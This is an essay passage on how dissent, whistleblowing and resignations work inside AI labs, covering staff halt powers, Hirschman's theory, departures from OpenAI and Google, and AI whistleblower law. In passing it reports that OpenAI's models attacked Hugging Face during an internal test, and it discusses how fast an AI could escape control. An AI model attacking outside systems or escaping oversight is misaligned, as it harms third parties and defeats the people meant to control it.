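Hastings-Woodhouse considers a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work, and runs it as a single project. She proposes a dissent channel for the project, modelled on the NRC's procedure. Members of the project's internal audit team would review a technical objection, a surrogate could protect the objector's identity, and the objector could appeal. She distinguishes this kind of procedure, which must try to resolve the dispute, from channels that only alert leaders to it and place little obligation on them to respond.

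The project would need something faster for emergencies. She draws partly on CRITIC, which American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a model's training immediately. A designated colleague would carry out the halt, and the employee might then have to justify it in writing within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the project's board.

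Factories and building sites already have rules that require an answer to dissent. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and many construction firms let workers refuse a dangerous job. American courts have protected the power to refuse a job, but not the broader power to stop everyone else's work.

One objection is that staff would halt training too often. Suppose a project has 1,000 technical staff, and each mistakenly halts training once every five years. That is 200 false alarms a year. If each pause lasts an hour, the project loses about 2% of its training time. If each lasts a day and no two overlap, it loses more than half. Letting junior staff start an hour's pause but not extend it would keep most of the protection while losing far less training time, provided that an hour is long enough for someone to recognise a real danger.

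Someone could also sabotage the project by using this power. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff might instead request a pause, which a risk team would have to consider quickly. This would make sabotage harder, but a warning would again have no effect until someone else believed it. She thinks the choice depends on how quickly an AI system could escape control, and experts disagree about that.

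Ending a pause may be harder than starting one. On an aircraft carrier, flights can resume once somebody finds the missing tool. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical teams to convince the board, with evidence, that continuing was safe. This would put the burden of proof on the case for continuing, which NASA's managers failed to do before the Challenger launch. But she accepts that nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Under her rules, a warning from one junior employee could therefore stop the project for a long time, even if nobody ever showed the warning was right.

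## Whistleblowing, resignation and the dissent that remains

An employee can take an objection through every internal procedure and still be overruled. Suppose the pump engineer appeals to the head of her division, who rules in writing that the endurance test was good enough. She can then drop the matter, take it to someone outside the company, or resign. If she resigns, the company loses the person who knows most about the faulty logging software, but her departure may make her colleagues take the fault seriously for the first time.

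### Hirschman's argument

The economist Albert Hirschman examined this trade-off in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He wrote about customers and party members as well as employees, and he used "voice" for any attempt to change an organisation instead of leaving it, including public protest. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every organisation sometimes gets worse at what it does, and many could recover if their leaders noticed in time.
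2. People who dislike the decline can leave or complain.
3. A departure costs the organisation money or skill, which gives its leaders a reason to take it seriously, but it doesn't tell them what to fix.
4. A complaint can tell them what to fix, but it is easier to ignore. Leaders are more likely to listen if the person complaining could plausibly leave.
5. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave when there is somewhere better to go.
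6. They would also have complained the most, so their departure reduces the pressure on the organisation to improve.
7. Loyalty makes some of them wait before leaving, which gives their complaints time to work.

One of Hirschman's main examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient even as it lost long-distance freight to lorries. The government covered its losses, so it hardly suffered when customers left, and those who left were the ones most likely to have complained. An AI company that can easily replace a departing researcher is in a similar position.

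A company can also look calmer after its most worried staff leave. Suppose 30 of 100 safety staff would openly object to a dangerous launch. Each year a third of these objectors leave, and only one in ten of their replacements would object. The number of objectors would fall to 21 after one year and to about 10 after three. Staff would appear more contented in a survey, although the company's products might be no safer.

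Hirschman also saw that leaving an organisation doesn't always get a person away from the harm it does. If an AI company caused a catastrophe, its former employees would suffer along with everyone else. A worried employee may feel that she has to stay to prevent the worst, and feel this more strongly as the company becomes more dangerous. Hirschman warned that this reasoning can keep people in place long after they should have left. People who don't want to give up a good job can also use it to justify staying.

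### Moving outward, one attempt at a time

In *Whistleblowing as a Protracted Process* (2019), Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips studied 868 cases from a British advice line and found that whistleblowing was usually a series of attempts to report a problem. People generally raised a concern inside their organisation at least twice before telling an outsider, if they told one at all, and they tended to look for someone more independent with each attempt. Much of the early research had treated whistleblowing as a single choice between reporting a problem and keeping quiet.

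The pump engineer might go to the test lead, then to his manager, the audit department, a regulator and finally a journalist. Each has less reason than the one before to protect the test lead, but probably also knows less about pumps. An outsider who hears only her report to the journalist may think she went straight to the press, even though her managers had already had several chances to deal with the problem.

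People who ring an advice line usually have an unresolved problem, so the study misses most of those whose manager fixed the problem when they first raised it. Beri and Baker found a similar shift towards outside reporting in their 30 well-known cases. Half the whistleblowers made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. One of the 30 was David Lochridge, who took his concerns to OceanGate's chief executive and then to a federal safety agency.

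### How often whistleblowers suffer

Between 57% and 67% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers faced retaliation, depending on whether cases with unclear evidence are counted. The most common forms were harassment (27–37%) and unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% of the sample and helped those of 17–30%. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

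The sample favours famous cases, and retaliation may help make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them meet retaliation. If journalists cover 30% of the cases with retaliation and 5% of the others, 60 of the 100 covered cases will involve retaliation, three times the true rate of 20%.

In the 2013 US National Business Ethics Survey of ordinary workers, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they had met retaliation. Most had reported to a supervisor, often about fairly minor matters, so an engineer who takes a safety dispute to a regulator probably faces a higher risk, though nobody has measured how much higher. Beri and Baker's estimate is also imprecise, because even a random sample of 30 with their results would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

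*Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, totalling 18,781 people, to find what predicts whistleblowing. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly correlated with whether people said they would report wrongdoing than with whether they actually did. A company that asks its staff whether they would report a danger may therefore learn little about whether they will.

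Features of the workplace, such as support from supervisors, seemed to predict retaliation best. If so, the engineer could learn more about her risk from how her managers treated the last person who complained than from her good record. These are correlations, though, and most of the studies relied on people's own accounts.

### Google's researchers and a new rival to OpenAI

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after a dispute about a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She answered that she would arrange to leave unless the company met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. Google said that it was accepting her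 resignation, but she said that it had fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had ignored relevant work and that the team had allowed too little time for review. In February 2021 Google also dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

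Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a protest letter. Google's chief executive apologised for the distress that Gebru's departure had caused, and the company changed how it reviewed research papers and handled senior staff departures. The paper came out in March 2021, and the dispute brought it many more readers. But Google kept building large language models, so the clearest effects were on its procedures and on public debate.

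The month that Gebru left Google, OpenAI announced that its vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, was leaving with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has since said that they wanted to put more weight on safety as models grew, and that arguing with someone else's vision is less productive than pursuing your own. OpenAI described the departure in friendlier terms at the time, saying that Amodei shared its goal of responsible AI and that the group planned a project focused more on research than on products.

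Anthropic began with a focus on research but became one of OpenAI's main commercial rivals, and each company now cites their competition as a reason not to slow down alone. The competition may also have raised safety standards. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy tying its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and OpenAI published a similar framework three months later. But the British government had asked AI companies for such policies before a summit that November, so OpenAI might have written one anyway.

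Anthropic's founders later faced dissent from their own staff. In February 2026 the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned with a letter about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI. He wrote that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The article counted five major model releases by Anthropic in the previous year. Jacob Coxon left seven months later. The dissenters of 2020 gained control over their own decisions by founding a careful company, but they still faced much the same commercial pressure.

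Anthropic also gave later dissenters at OpenAI another place to work. On Hirschman's theory, OpenAI's managers have more reason to listen to a safety researcher who could join a rival, but she is also more likely to leave before she has changed anything.

### The end of OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other.

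The departures of Sutskever and Leike from OpenAI show why outsiders can learn little about what is wrong from a resignation alone. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. Leike said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*) and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Without his explanation, outsiders could have attributed both departures to the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, which Sutskever had supported.

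The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a member of the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation had shocked him and that the company was splitting up the team and merging it into others. OpenAI said this would integrate the work more closely with the rest of its research. Altman said Leike was right that the company had much more to do.

A company can have good reasons to spread its safety researchers across product teams. They may hear of problems sooner, and their warnings don't have to pass between groups. But the researchers then answer to managers with launch dates to meet, and they lose colleagues who would have backed them up. To tell which happened at OpenAI, outsiders would need to know whether the same people continued the same work, how much computing power they had, and who reported on the work to the board.

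After the departures, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, which at first included Altman. That September it became an independent committee without him, with the power to delay a release. The departures probably added to the pressure to create the committee, but no public document shows that they caused it, and the board had another reason to act in May because OpenAI had just begun training a new model.

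OpenAI disbanded another group in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for more powerful AI, left to do independent research. He said he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about what he thought OpenAI needed to do. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team, whose seven members worked to keep the company true to its aim of benefiting humanity. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, said the team's research was "wrapping up" and became "chief futurist". By the autumn he too had left, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*.

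Three such groups ended in less than two years. OpenAI may have kept losing interest in long-term safety, or it may have kept reorganising, as fast-growing companies do. Either way, an employee with a concern about a future model had to find out again who was responsible for it.

### The departures of 2026

Journalists often grouped the resignations of February 2026 together, though the people leaving gave very different reasons. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in a *New York Times* essay over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that OpenAI would come under pressure to break its own advertising rules. OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and that they would not affect ChatGPT's answers. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left the same week with friendly public messages, although Musk suggested he had pushed them out.

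Of these four people, only Sharma worked mainly on safety, and his letter was about much more than AI. Axios noted at the time that most people at the companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage. It is hard to trace any change at OpenAI or Anthropic to that week's resignations.

Ordinary turnover can also look like a protest. Mint lists ten prominent people who left OpenAI in 2026 before Robinson. They include the heads of ethics and safety systems, but also the chief operating, revenue and marketing officers. If 15% of a company's staff leave every year, a safety team of 20 will lose about three people a year at that rate, even if nobody on it disagrees with the company.

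David Robinson's departure that autumn was more clearly a protest. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and called for them to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

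He mainly objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as models became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A company can learn from small failures this way, but the method stops working once a single failure could do unacceptable harm.

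Robinson also explained why he had not stayed to fight for large changes to the company's staffing and culture. He said he and his colleagues were always too busy with the next model. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian article about the essay, reports his conclusion that companies also need outside pressure. He hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, which shows that he planned for publicity but doesn't affect whether he was right.

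OpenAI replied that it strengthens its safeguards as models become more capable, and that it can stop training or delay a release when it needs to. It was already pausing some training when the essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused the pause, though what Robinson had said inside the company might have contributed. In September, before he left, he wrote publicly that OpenAI was changing "significantly by the day", but that he did not know whether it was changing fast enough.

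Around the same time, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no report linking the dismissals to Robinson's resignation. The commentator Gwern had argued earlier that OpenAI was policing its remaining staff for leaks and that most of the people behind its early success had left. Companies need to protect their secrets, but employees who see colleagues dismissed over a leak may also become more careful about raising concerns.

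Hirschman's theory predicts that a company will hear less dissent as its most worried people leave. OpenAI doesn't fit that prediction well. It lost the leaders of its Superalignment team in 2024, yet far more AI company staff signed a public letter in 2026 than signed one in 2024. The companies had grown, their models had become more capable, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed many people who had not been worried. New dissenters may have appeared faster than the old ones left. Dissent might have been stronger still, or better informed, if Leike and his colleagues had stayed.

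### A critic with a vote

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He had worked at the company from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent a standard method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. After leaving, he founded a research centre that studies whether AI models could threaten the people who make them.

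In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said the figures stated his beliefs and did not come from a model. They imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He said he joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

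Christiano sits on the Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*. He can put his opinions directly to the other members and vote, whereas an employee who shared those opinions would have to persuade a manager to pass them upwards.

His authority has limits. He is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*), and he is one member of a committee. A veto over releases also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so refusing to release them would not have prevented the attack. Formal power does not always hold in a crisis either. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but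 he was back within five days.

Appointing a critic can also make an organisation more comfortable ignoring criticism. James Thomson, a former White House official, described in 1968 how this happened with officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues listened politely, felt better for having heard the other side, and discounted objections they could predict. The doubters' consciences were clearer too, which made it easier for them to stay. Hirschman used the account to explain how an organisation can tame its dissenters by giving them a recognised role.

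Christiano seems to have anticipated this worry. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. A refused release or a published disagreement would be evidence that his seat matters. OpenAI did delay GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, but it attributed the delay to its internal safety standards, so it is unclear what part he or the committee played.

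### Legal protection for telling outsiders

Most people who object never get a seat on the board, and what happens to them if they take their concerns outside the organisation depends partly on the law. The European Union protects whistleblowers generally under a 2019 directive, and its AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The United States has no federal law of this kind for AI, though the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create one.

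| | EU directive, as applied to the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Still pending on 5 November 2026 |
| Who has protection | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of the AI Act | Security failures, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to deal with a specific danger |
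| Whom they can tell | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Managers, Congress or the Justice Department |
| If the employer retaliates | The employer must prove that it acted for another reason | The worker can get the job back, with double back pay |

The directive requires a company or authority to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to say within three months what it is doing in response. Employees can report to an authority without telling their managers first. They can go to the press if earlier reports did not lead to proper action, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if the authority seems unlikely to act. Employees who turn out to be wrong are still protected if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported.

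But the directive protects reports of broken rules, and an employee may think the rules themselves are too weak. The AI Act also exempts research and testing on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Staff who worried in November 2026 about models the companies used only internally might therefore have had no breach to report. An engineer dismissed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use European employment law.

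American law has a similar gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that AI staff fear aren't illegal yet. The proposed Act would partly close the gap by protecting people who report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. It would give them up to six years to bring a claim but offer no reward, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). California's SB 53 already protects some staff, though Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

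Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill went to the health, education and labour committee, and 22 organisations later wrote to the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 its main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. Senators from both parties blocked a series of bills that week, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026).

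If the Act hasn't passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and many of them promised closer oversight of AI companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that it was still unclear what form this oversight would take.

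Even a good law can be hard to use, because employers rarely say they are punishing someone for speaking. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If a court found the evidence evenly balanced, an employee would win under the European rule but lose where employees have to prove retaliation.

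### Staying or leaving

The best reason to stay is that insiders can see and change things that outsiders can't. Nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model, and a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date. Lochridge, for example, had left OceanGate long before Titan's sensors recorded a change in its hull.

The strongest evidence that patience can work comes from the healthcare team that Satterstrom and her colleagues followed. Its members could revive rejected ideas only because they were still on the team. But most of those ideas were for running a clinic better, not warnings of a catastrophe.

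The clearest evidence that resigning can change an AI company is the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he thought this could cost him nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped the terms within weeks of the press reporting them. His willingness to lose the money made his sincerity hard to doubt. However, the change required little of OpenAI and did not affect its schedule. No departure from an AI company has yet produced such a quick and traceable change in how the company trains or tests its models.

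Staying can also wear a dissenter down. In Prislin's experiment, people who met constant rejection argued less and less convincingly. An employee who accepts one small compromise after another may also stop noticing how far she has moved from her original position. Her presence may help the company if customers and new recruits take it as a sign that careful people are in charge.

The better choice also depends on how soon the danger might arrive. Suppose staying gives the engineer a 3% chance each year of changing an important decision, and a public resignation gives her a single 8% chance. If the dangerous launch is two years away, staying gives her about a 6% chance, so resigning now is better than staying throughout. If it is three years away, staying gives her nearly 9%. She could also stay for two years and then resign, which would give her about 13%, provided the company doesn't dismiss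 her first and her two more years of work don't make the product more dangerous.

The invented figures don't account for who would replace her. If the company would hire someone equally careful, it loses little when she leaves, and the public gains a critic who can speak freely. If her replacement would approve whatever the test lead wanted, her departure might remove the only check on him. She can limit the damage by filing the restart logs where others will find them, asking a colleague to follow up, and giving her reasons in writing before she leaves.
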